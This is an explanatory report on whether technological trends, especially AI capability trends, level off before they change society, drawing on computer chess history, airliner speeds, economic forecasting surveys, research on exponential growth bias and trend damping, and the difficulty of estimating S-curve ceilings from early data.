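# Whether technological trends level off before they change society

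## What it means for a trend to level off before it matters

Technologies often improve at a steady, measurable pace for decades. Computers become faster, solar panels become cheaper, and chess programs become stronger. Many people accept these measurements but expect the improvement to level off before it causes large changes in work, wealth or daily life. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers now debate this expectation mostly in connection with artificial intelligence, but it is older than the current AI boom. Computer chess is a clear early example because chess ratings measure how strong a player is.

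In 1990 the strongest chess machine was Deep Thought, which had begun as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed above 2600 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. An average tournament player was rated about 1500. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, by Deep Thought's builders Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), explained what rating its successor would probably reach. Programmers had found in the 1970s that each extra half-move of look-ahead (a move by one side) added about 200 points. Looking one half-move further means examining roughly six times as many positions. The successor, then being designed at IBM, would be more than 1,000 times as fast, so it could look nearly four half-moves further and gain about 800 points. That would bring it to 3400, some 500 points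 above the highest rating that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had ever held. A 500-point lead predicts a score of about 95 percent.

Kasparov did not dispute the speed, and he granted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters. "But not Karpov and me!" he added, referring to Anatoly Karpov, the former champion and his challenger that year. He argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's weaknesses. So he expected machines to surpass nearly all human players but level off just below him.

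Kasparov had some grounds for this, since a faster experimental version of Deep Thought had lost to him easily the year before. Hsu also doubted the figure of 3400, calling it a "simple minded extrapolation" in a reply to Jean Marc Alliot's Usenet post *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (1990). But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov under standard tournament time controls, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records. Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that the machine evaluated 200 million moves a second, a fifth of the speed he had thought he could withstand. The engineers had also misjudged the date, having hoped to win as early as 1992.

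### Trends, ceilings and thresholds

A trend is a sustained change over time in a measured quantity, such as a price, a speed or a rating. A trend plateaus when its growth falls to near zero and stays there, and the ceiling is the level at which this happens. A social effect is a change in how people outside the technology's own field live, work, spend or govern themselves. The threshold for an effect is the level of the measured quantity at which the effect becomes possible or worthwhile. In the chess case, the quantity was the machine's rating, the threshold was the champion's strength, and Kasparov expected the ceiling to be slightly below that threshold. A lost chess match is a small social effect, but the same terms apply to large ones.

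Arguments about trends often involve two kinds of growth. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each period, so its doubling time is constant. Logistic growth, whose curve is also called an S-curve or sigmoid, is almost exponential at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. Scott Alexander notes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that an epidemic roughly follows this curve. Cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, and the total levels off once few such people remain. In the table, both kinds of growth start at 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

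| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

For the first four doubling times the columns hardly differ, and slightly noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling between the sixth and seventh doubling times. This is its inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and begins to fall. In the exponential column, most of the gain comes very late. After eight of the ten doubling times, the quantity is still only a quarter of its final value.

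If a social effect has its threshold at 60, both quantities cross it, the logistic one a little over one doubling time after the exponential one. If the threshold is 200 instead, the exponential quantity crosses it before the eighth doubling, while the logistic one never does. Every growth process eventually levels off, but that fact alone settles very little, because a trend can level off well above the point where it changes society.

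### The plateau-first view

The plateau-first view is the expectation that a trend's ceiling lies below the threshold for large social effects. Since the trend is still rising, the ceiling must also lie above today's level. The view therefore places the ceiling inside a definite interval:

today's level < ceiling < threshold

How demanding it is for a trend to level off before it matters depends on how far the trend is from the threshold at which it starts to matter. A trend two doublings below the threshold has to stop almost at once, while one thirty doublings below can double many more times and still stop short of it.

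Anyone who says a trend will level off before it matters is claiming that improvement will end at about a certain level (the ceiling) and that large effects require a higher one (the threshold). These claims need different evidence. Engineers and people who study growth curves can say something about the ceiling. Finding the threshold requires knowing what employers, customers or armies would do with a better machine, and what else they would need before they could use it.

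A person can also be wrong about whether a trend will level off but closer to right about how much it will matter. Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, since "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 its impact on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Twenty-five years later, Krugman conceded that he had been wrong about the growth but defended much of the rest. He pointed out that official statistics show only a modest and fairly short rise in productivity growth from the mid-1990s, and no great boom over the full 25 years. Productivity figures miss a good deal, as he acknowledged, and they are a poor guide to how the internet changed politics or friendship. By that measure, however, the internet's economic effect stayed moderate even as its growth continued.

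In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and economic impact separately. They surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public on how capable AI would be by 2030, and on what would happen to the US economy at each level of capability. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5 percent, only slightly above the usual official projections. Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The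 answers date from before March 2026, and views on the pace of AI progress may have changed since.

It helps when a sceptic names a threshold that others can check. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether an AI agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would change his view, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He answered that it would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

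### Four orders of events

A trend, its ceiling and a given effect can come in four orders.

1. The trend stops below the threshold. The Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots, and today's airliners cruise at about 480 to 510. The main reason, according to the aeronautics professor Mark Drela in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, is that flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile. A two-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles would take about twice that speed, and airlines do not offer one.

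2. The trend crosses the threshold while it is still growing. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level and then went on improving for at least another 11, by the count in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Andy Jones's essay on horses describes engines in a similar way.

3. The trend stops above the threshold, and the effects come later. Airliners had reached their present speed by the 1960s, when tickets could cost up to five times what they do now, as Mental Floss' *Why Planes Don't Fly Any Faster Than They Did in the 1960s* notes. Cheap mass air travel came afterwards, at the same speed.

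4. The effects, or the fear of them, stop the trend. Supersonic jets make a sonic boom, and US law barred commercial jets from breaking the sound barrier over land, a ban still in force when The NESS (2017) described it. High cost also did much to end supersonic passenger flight, so the noise was only part of the cause.

Whether a trend levels off before it matters depends on which effect one has in mind. Airliner speeds levelled off in the 1960s, when planes were too slow to cross a continent in two hours but fast enough for package holidays.

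The orders are also hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. Whether a trend has stopped short or its effects are merely late, its line is flat and the world looks much as it did before. When people stop a trend because they fear its effect, it may well level off below the threshold, as the plateau-first view predicts. But such a plateau is not a reason to ignore the trend, because it came about when people took the effect seriously and acted.

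### Slower growth, and halts in a single measure

People often say that a trend has levelled off when it has only slowed. Suppose a trend will change society once it reaches 64 times today's level, which is six doublings away. It will get there in six years if it doubles every year, and in eighteen if it doubles every three years. The extra twelve years may be very valuable to those who have to prepare, but the trend will still reach the threshold unless it stops growing first.

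An S-curve keeps rising after its inflection point, and a logistic curve still has half of its total height ahead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) re-examined the best-known AI trend, the time horizon, using measurements published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes with 50 percent probability. The paper fitted an S-curve to the measurements and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, before the paper was written. It argued that the data supported plateauing growth about as well as exponential growth, but acknowledged that it was not clear that progress would plateau.

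A technology may keep improving after one measure of it levels off. Airliners stopped getting faster, but flying kept getting cheaper. In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined some kinds of computer hardware still improving after others had levelled off. Scores on a test may also go flat because it has too few hard questions. In early 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, because the model had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours.

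A measure can also mislead in the opposite direction, by rising faster than a technology's practical usefulness. Krugman complained in 1998 that computers had become enormously more powerful while word processing had hardly improved since the late 1980s. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case about AI, using figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. For tasks that AI completes with 80 percent reliability, Naam calculates that the task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. His calculation depends on converting a general index of AI capability into task lengths, a step that critics have questioned. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who uses a benchmark chart alone to judge when AI will reach a threshold for office work.

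### Who expects what today

Some people, including Alexander, expect trends to continue unless there is a specific reason for them to stop. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some worrying level. The philosopher Dan Williams reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many in AI safety research go further and expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI within a few years and to transform the world soon after.

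*The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a September 2026 opinion piece in News India Times, argues that AI's power "is unlikely to keep climbing", because AI was applied first in fields such as mathematics and coding, where feedback is quick and clear, and the remaining problems reward intelligence less. The claim is more about usefulness than test scores. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who called a wall "a clear possibility" but a stall in progress "a minority scenario".

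A third group accepts that progress will continue but expects society to change slowly anyway. Williams, who leans this way himself, counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among its members, and Narayanan's essay with Sayash Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology", is its best-known statement. Many economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues reasoned similarly. Some pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity only after lags of several decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. This view and the plateau-first view both predict a fairly quiet next few years, but they disagree about what comes afterwards and what a quiet year is evidence of. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the growth of capability from its diffusion (its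 spread into actual use), and treats each as something that can be fast or slow. If capability grew fast inside the laboratories and diffusion stayed slow, people outside would see little of the trend until a company decided to release its systems.

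## Why people expect trends to level off

People forecast less growth than a trend implies even when they know nothing about what drives it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by showing people a rising series and asking them to continue it, and they have found two separate habits. In exponential growth bias, people underestimate the future values of an exponentially growing quantity because they misjudge how fast it grows. In trend damping, people forecast less change than the observed trend implies, whether the trend is a straight line or a curve. People who damp a trend may simply expect it to slow down, and they may be right.

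### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on how people judge exponential growth. They showed people an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, which read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess intuitively what it would be in 1979 if nothing stopped the growth. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. Someone who instead adds the latest yearly increase of 93 five times gets only 613. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022), a survey of the research by two legal scholars, reports that in some versions of the experiment 90 percent of participants gave less than half the right answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Showing people a graph did not improve their guesses, and neither did asking them to estimate each of the five years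 in turn.

Wagenaar and his colleagues described the answers with a simple formula that assumes people apply a constant growth factor that is much too small. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that most people took account of only about a fifth of the true exponent when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. For the pollution series, a fifth of the exponent means growth of 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent, and a forecast of about 400 for 1979. The formula also has a second constant, which differed a good deal between people. Other researchers prefer other formulas, and there may be no single right one. When two psychologists asked people to describe their reasoning, about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if growth were linear.

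The 1975 study has serious flaws. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann 2022) used it as a case study of flawed research that later work kept citing. Teichman and Zamir summarise two of the criticisms: the numbers did not follow an exact exponential function, and air pollution need not grow exponentially at all. The second criticism weakens the study as evidence about plateaus, because a participant who answered 5,000 may have understood the growth and expected it to slow.

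Later experiments are less open to this objection. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). On average, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates lay close to a straight line. They underestimated the growth over the five days by an average of 45.7 percent. They were estimating past cases, so an expected slowdown cannot explain their answers.

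Exponential growth bias also differs from expecting a plateau, and in one respect works against it. In a 1979 experiment by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, people predicted when a pond would fill with duckweed, shown as small squares spreading exponentially across a larger one. As Teichman and Zamir point out, anyone who underestimates growth in a closed space will overestimate how long the space lasts, so the bias leads people to expect the ceiling too late. It can explain why someone thinks a threshold is a long way off, but not why they expect growth to level off before reaching it.

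### Ways to reduce the bias

People estimate exponential growth better when they hear about doubling times instead of growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, in late March 2020. They excluded students of science and mathematics. Everyone read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated the situation 30 days later without a calculator. One group read that cases grew by 9 or 26 percent a day. The other read that cases doubled every eight or three days, which describes the same growth. Both groups also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from the faster rate to the slower one.

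| Question | Right answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When participants were given doubling times, their median answer for slow growth was no longer biased, but their median answer for fast growth was still only a quarter of the correct one. Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it, since more than four in five participants in each group thought that most of the others had guessed too low. Participants did worst on the question about slowing the disease, which resembles the common question of how much difference it makes if a technological trend continues at a lower rate. Readers can convert a growth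 rate into an approximate doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage.

People also underestimate exponential growth less when it is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by equal factors. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extrapolated linear and exponential trends. They extended the linear trends accurately but underestimated the exponential ones when the data were noisy, whether they pointed to a spot on the graph or named a number. The bias was smaller when the scale was logarithmic, when the graph showed a clean curve instead of scattered points, and when people knew more mathematics. Ciccione and colleagues could explain the errors by assuming that people sometimes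 mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upward but grows far less in the long run.

However, a logarithmic scale can make values harder to read. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), students in Vilnius looked at invented coronavirus figures for three countries. With a logarithmic scale, 96 percent correctly judged which of two countries the third would come to resemble, compared with 60 percent with an ordinary scale. But only 42 percent could read off the number of cases on a given day, compared with 86 percent with the ordinary scale. Charts of technology trends often use logarithmic scales, so a reader may extend the line correctly and still misjudge the level it reaches.

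People also grasp the same growth more easily when it appears as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the pollution figures to get 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. It is much easier to believe that five more steps bring this series down to 3 than that 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 lead up to 22,026. In their experiment with 35 students and declining series like this one, about a quarter answered in line with the correct calculation, and most of the rest underestimated much less than people had with rising series. Many technology trends can be shown either way. For example, a chart can show how much computing a dollar buys, which rises, or what a given amount of computing costs, which falls. On this evidence, the cost chart should give people a better sense of the pace.

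Extra data do not seem to help. In Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), people did somewhat better with fewer points, probably because the jumps between them looked more dramatic. Cash prizes for accuracy made no difference in the studies that Teichman and Zamir review, and in one of those studies a calculator didn't help either. Prompt feedback worked very well when people predicted one step at a time, but someone forecasting a technology twenty years ahead doesn't get prompt feedback.

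### Trend damping and its three explanations

When people forecast from a graph, they usually place their forecasts below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, set out to discover why. They compared three explanations:

- Under-adjustment. Forecasters start from the last data point, or from the average of the series, move in the direction of the trend, and stop too soon.
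- The mix of series. Earlier experimenters had shown each person many series, some rising and some falling. If people pull every forecast towards the average trend they have seen, they will flatten the steep ones, and damping is a product of the experiment.
- Adaptation. People have learned from life that growth tends to slow. Animal populations, tumours and the use of new technologies often follow S-curves, and people expect a new series to behave in a similar way.

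Harvey and Reimers ran their first experiment online and kept 662 of the 793 sets of data after removing repeat participants and extreme answers. Each participant played an adviser to a company, looked at 20 graphs of sales over 50 periods, and clicked where they expected the next eight points to fall. One group saw a mixture of flattening, straight and accelerating curves, while the other saw only accelerating curves, some of them very steep. Two of the accelerating curves appeared in both groups, so that Harvey and Reimers could check whether forecasts for a curve depended on the other curves participants saw.

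As expected, participants damped the steep curves, forecasting less growth than the curves implied. For the flattening curves, they forecast more growth than implied, which Harvey and Reimers named anti-damping and which nobody had demonstrated before. Anti-damping counts against the under-adjustment explanation, because a forecaster who moves too little from the last point would fall short of a rising trend, not overshoot it. Participants whose other curves were steeper also gave higher forecasts for the two shared curves, as both the mix-of-series and adaptation explanations would predict. Noisier data strengthened both damping and anti-damping.

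The second experiment used straight lines and 299 British participants, who received a small payment and could earn more for accuracy. They continued the shallowest line too steeply, at 0.89 pixels per period instead of 0.6, and the steepest not steeply enough, at 5.42 instead of 6.2. The other lines people saw again affected their estimates. When the data were noisy, they continued a line with a slope of 3.8 at 3.15 if the other lines were mostly shallower, and at 3.90 if most were steeper. Paying for accuracy did not eliminate these errors, and under-adjustment again failed to explain why people exaggerated the shallow lines.

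In the third experiment each person saw a single graph, so the mix of series could not cause any damping. The 1,265 participants still clearly damped the straight and accelerating trends, and they showed weaker anti-damping with flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people bring to the task a sense of how fast things normally grow, and that they flatten trends that are steeper than this and steepen shallower ones.

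The case for adaptation is good but has a weakness. If under-adjustment causes damping, and the mix of series caused the anti-damping in the first two experiments, then those two explanations would together account for nearly all the results. The only result against them would be the anti-damping in the third experiment, which had no mix. But that anti-damping disappears when all 450 participants who saw the flattening curve stay in the analysis, including those who gave extreme answers, whereas the damping of straight and accelerating trends appears however extreme answers are treated. Some researchers also still favor anchoring explanations. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, tested 1,620 people and found that those who saw a series one value at a time forecast the next value better than those who saw it all at once. They argue that people who watch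 a series unfold anchor on its latest values, while people who see the whole series anchor on its average.

Other evidence supports the view that experience matters. A 1983 study by Gideon Keren, which Harvey and Reimers cite, asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices that had been rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, damped the trend much less than the Canadians did. None of these experiments was about technological progress, and none can show that a particular sceptic about AI is just following a habit. But hardly anything in ordinary life doubles every year. If people judge new trends by the growth they are used to, they would probably damp such a trend very heavily, whether or not there was any reason for the growth to stop.

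Participants in the third experiment also forecast slightly higher values when a graph was labelled as a company's profits than when it was labelled as its losses. This may be optimism, or people may expect somebody to act against a harmful trend. Harvey and Reimers lean towards the first explanation, but their experiment could not distinguish between the two.

### Whether damping is a mistake

In the experiments, damping was an error because the series kept following a formula. Real series often change course, and a forecaster who allows for that may do better than one who extends the line. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested this with a statistical method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. At the time, Gardner was working on demand forecasts for US Navy inventories, where overestimates filled warehouses with unneeded spare parts.

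Their method starts from two estimates, the current level of a series and its current trend per period, both of which give more weight to recent data. An ordinary linear forecast adds the full trend for every period ahead. Gardner and McKenzie added a damping parameter, φ (phi), which normally lies between 0 and 1, and shrank the trend by this factor each period:

forecast for h periods ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h)

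For a series with a level of 100, a trend of 10 per period and φ = 0.9, the forecast adds 9 in the first period, 8.1 in the second, about 7.3 in the third, and so on. After ten periods the sum in brackets is about 5.9, so the forecast is about 159, compared with 200 without damping. The sum never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 here, so the forecast never exceeds 190. With φ = 1 there is no damping, and with φ = 0 the forecast is a flat line. Forecasters can use a computer to find the value of φ that would have worked best on the earlier part of the series. This value is near 1 for strong, steady trends and lower for noisy or erratic ones.

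Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had assembled for a forecasting competition. They hid the last part of each series and compared it with the forecasts. Damping made little difference one period ahead, where the average error was 8.3 percent with it and 8.7 percent without it. The average error was 16.7 percent with damping and 19.9 percent without it at twelve periods ahead, and 21.7 and 24.8 percent at eighteen. The median errors differed less than the averages, which suggests that much of the benefit came from preventing very large misses.

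Harvey and Reimers report that a similar comparison on the 3,003 series of the third Makridakis competition confirmed that damping improved longer-range forecasts. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that the method damped the trend to some degree in 84 percent of the series, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. It allowed a strong trend to continue in only about 12 percent. The Theta method beat the damped trend in that competition, but it is also conservative, since it amounts to using half the slope of a straight line through the data.

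So people who expect a typical business trend to weaken are often right. But the experiments don't show how much weakening they should expect, because nobody compared how much people damped trends with the amount of damping that would have worked best on real series.

### From sales figures to technology

These results may not apply directly to technology, but they give forecasters a reason to expect a technological trend to weaken, since trends usually do. Gardner quotes similar advice from Steven Schnaars, whose 1989 book *Megamistakes* reviewed thirty years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars told readers to cut or damp any trend estimate they received, and to be especially suspicious of accelerating growth, which had led to the largest errors. The forecasts he reviewed are closer to the subject of this report than forecasts about spare parts are.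 But the size of a market depends on how many people want a product as well as on how good the technology gets, so a forecaster can overestimate sales without overestimating technical progress. A later section covers the record of technology cost forecasts.

The competition series differ from long technology trends. Most of the 1,001 series recorded company sales, industry sales, national economic statistics or population figures. The longest forecasts reached six years ahead for yearly data, two years for quarterly data and 18 months for monthly data, so the competitions did not test forecasts of twenty or thirty years. Growth has more time to run into obstacles over thirty years, which is a reason to damp the trend more, but the competitions don't show how much more.

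Damping also helped least on the series that most resembled a steady technology trend. In a sample of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined more closely, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend, and the method damped only about a fifth of them, with no gain in average accuracy. The benefit came from quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were much more erratic. The sample had only 20 yearly series, so this evidence is thin, but it agrees with the results of a commercial system that damped every trend. When a series had a strong trend, that system's long-range forecasts were well below the data. Gardner warns that his own method may also forecast too little growth in such cases. A quantity that has grown at nearly the same percentage rate for decades calls for a φ close to 1.

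The competitions compared damping with straight-line growth, but most of the trends at issue here are exponential. The limit of a damped exponential trend depends heavily on whether the forecaster damps growth in the quantity itself or in its logarithm. Suppose a quantity has just doubled from 50 to 100. If the forecaster takes the latest gain of 50 as the trend and damps it with φ = 0.9, the forecast will never exceed 550, which is about two and a half more doublings. If the forecaster damps growth in the logarithm by the same factor, the trend is one doubling per period and the limit is nine more doublings, or 51,200, which is more than 90 times the first limit. The table uses the logarithmic version.

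| Periods ahead | Doublings without damping | Doublings with φ = 0.9 | Multiple of today's level with φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 58 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.9 | 240 |
| Eventually | no limit | 9 | 512 |

Damping greatly changes forecasts for the distant future, since an undamped trend would multiply the quantity by about a million in twenty periods. It may have much less effect on whether the trend crosses a given threshold. If the threshold is six doublings away, as in the earlier example, the undamped trend reaches it in the sixth period and the damped one in the eleventh. The trend would stop short of that threshold only if φ were about 0.86 or lower. With φ = 0.8, the quantity would level off after four more doublings, at 16 times today's level.

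The limit of nine doublings assumes that the quantity doubles once per period. If it doubles every two years and φ is 0.9 per year, the limit is four and a half doublings, or about 23 times today's level. That is enough to cross a threshold at 20 times today's level but not one at 30. A general expectation that trends weaken is therefore compatible with either outcome, and defending the plateau-first view requires a reason to expect strong damping in the particular case. A long, steady record isn't such a reason by itself, because fitting φ to it gives a value near 1, and estimating a ceiling directly from the data is difficult for separate reasons.

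## What the data can say about when a trend will stop

For most of a trend's life, the measurements contain very little information about where its ceiling is, even though an S-curve bends before it flattens. Software can fit an S-curve to almost any rising series and will return a ceiling anyway.

### The logistic formula

The logistic curve follows from a single assumption about how fast a quantity grows at any moment:

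rate of growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half the ceiling the bracket has fallen to one half, and near the ceiling it approaches zero. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles each period, its level after t periods is

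y(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

The table shows two such curves, whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three periods the levels differ by only 6 percent, and a forecaster whose measurements are off by 10 percent cannot tell the curves apart. After five periods the gap is wide enough to see, but only for someone who already knows the initial growth rate. Forecasters normally have to estimate that rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate hides the difference. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 that starts by growing 90 percent per period, instead of doubling, stays within 9 percent of the first curve for five periods. By the tenth period this curve has reached 380, while the first is at 91.

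*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate early. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate, k, because it drives the early growth, but almost none about the ceiling, L, which matters only once growth slows. After the inflection point, new data give a precise estimate of the ceiling but add little about the initial rate. In the simulations of *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), estimates of the ceiling from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve had an extremely wide margin of error.

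Better measurements would not always help. The logistic formula assumes that growth weakens from the beginning, in proportion to the level reached, but real processes need not behave like that. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Before that point, even perfect measurements fit every ceiling at least twice the current level equally well. They also simulated two epidemics in populations made up of a small group and a large one with different immunity. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New products can spread in a similar way, because the first buyers are enthusiasts whose behaviour may be no guide to how many other people will ever want one.

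### How accurate fitted ceilings are

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added errors, and made some 35,000 fits to see how far the estimated ceilings missed the true ones. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent.

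That is a respectable result, but it comes late in the trend. A trend at half its ceiling has only one doubling left. If the threshold for a social effect is six doublings away, a forecaster who follows this rule cannot tell whether the trend will reach it until the trend is within one doubling of its ceiling or has passed the threshold. The forecaster also has to know that the data cover half of the curve, which is hard without knowing the ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which a fit becomes certain once most of the development has happened and a forecast is of little use. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that some specialists do not trust any ceiling estimated before the midpoint.

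The method can be very precise late in a curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to all the oil the United States had produced by traditional extraction. The data covered 85 percent of the curve, and the margin of error on the ceiling was 2.8 percent.

Early fits also tend to level off too soon and too low. After making 15,000 to 20,000 fits, Modis wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that every program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years, even though he had tried to correct for the bias. He correctly replied to critics that this was within the expected error, but that is not very reassuring. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to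 the present and the ceiling at about twice today's level. One likely reason is that early data show no sign of a very high ceiling, while a low ceiling can slightly improve the fit because the program can treat a chance dip in the latest points as the start of a slowdown.

*A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would never exceed 197 million. That ceiling was about twice the 1910 count of 92 million, largely because a logistic curve is symmetrical and its ceiling is always exactly twice its level at the inflection point. With the same parameters in a less restrictive formula, Pearl would have predicted 317 million people for 2020, when the census counted about 331 million. The less restrictive formula benefits from hindsight, but Pearl had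 no evidence that the growth would be symmetrical either.

Sandberg and colleagues advise forecasters to treat a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, although a process that starts to weaken strongly at a very low level can end up below that ceiling. Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling, "within reason". Neither method can produce a reliable estimate from early data, but both help forecasters avoid mistaking an artifact of the fitting software for a finding about the trend. The same caution applies to the S-curve fitted to AI time horizons, which has an inflection point less than a year before the paper appeared.

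### A bend in the curve

Growth can slow without approaching a ceiling, so even a visible slowdown doesn't show that a trend will stop. Spain locked down in mid-March 2020 during the coronavirus epidemic, and by 29 March the curve of active cases was clearly bending. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model in which people move in and out of confinement, and it matched the Spanish data well. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26 percent of the outcomes consistent with the data, while in the other 74 percent cases kept growing exponentially at a lower rate.

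Cases did peak around 18 April, after the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March. No one could have predicted the peak from the bend alone. Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, and the range of possible futures was still wide. Adding more days of data did not always narrow it.

Like an epidemic, a technology can settle into a lower rate of growth, which only delays when it crosses a threshold.

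### Successive S-curves

A ceiling usually applies to one method, but the trend people care about may span several. The precise estimate for American oil, for example, covers only traditional extraction, and newer methods add to that total. Modis describes a series of S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. In his idealised pattern, a new process is about 3 percent complete when the old one is about 90 percent complete, so total growth slows and quickens in waves but does not stop.

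Suppose each method improves a quantity a hundredfold before it flattens, and a new method arrives every ten years. Over fifty years the quantity grows ten-billion-fold, and on a logarithmic chart the five S-curves merge into a slightly wavy line with a doubling time of about a year and a half. An engineer could correctly calculate the limit of the fifth method and still be wrong to expect the trend to stop there. But if the sixth method takes twenty years to arrive, the line will be flat for about a decade, and no one could have predicted this from the fifth method's data.

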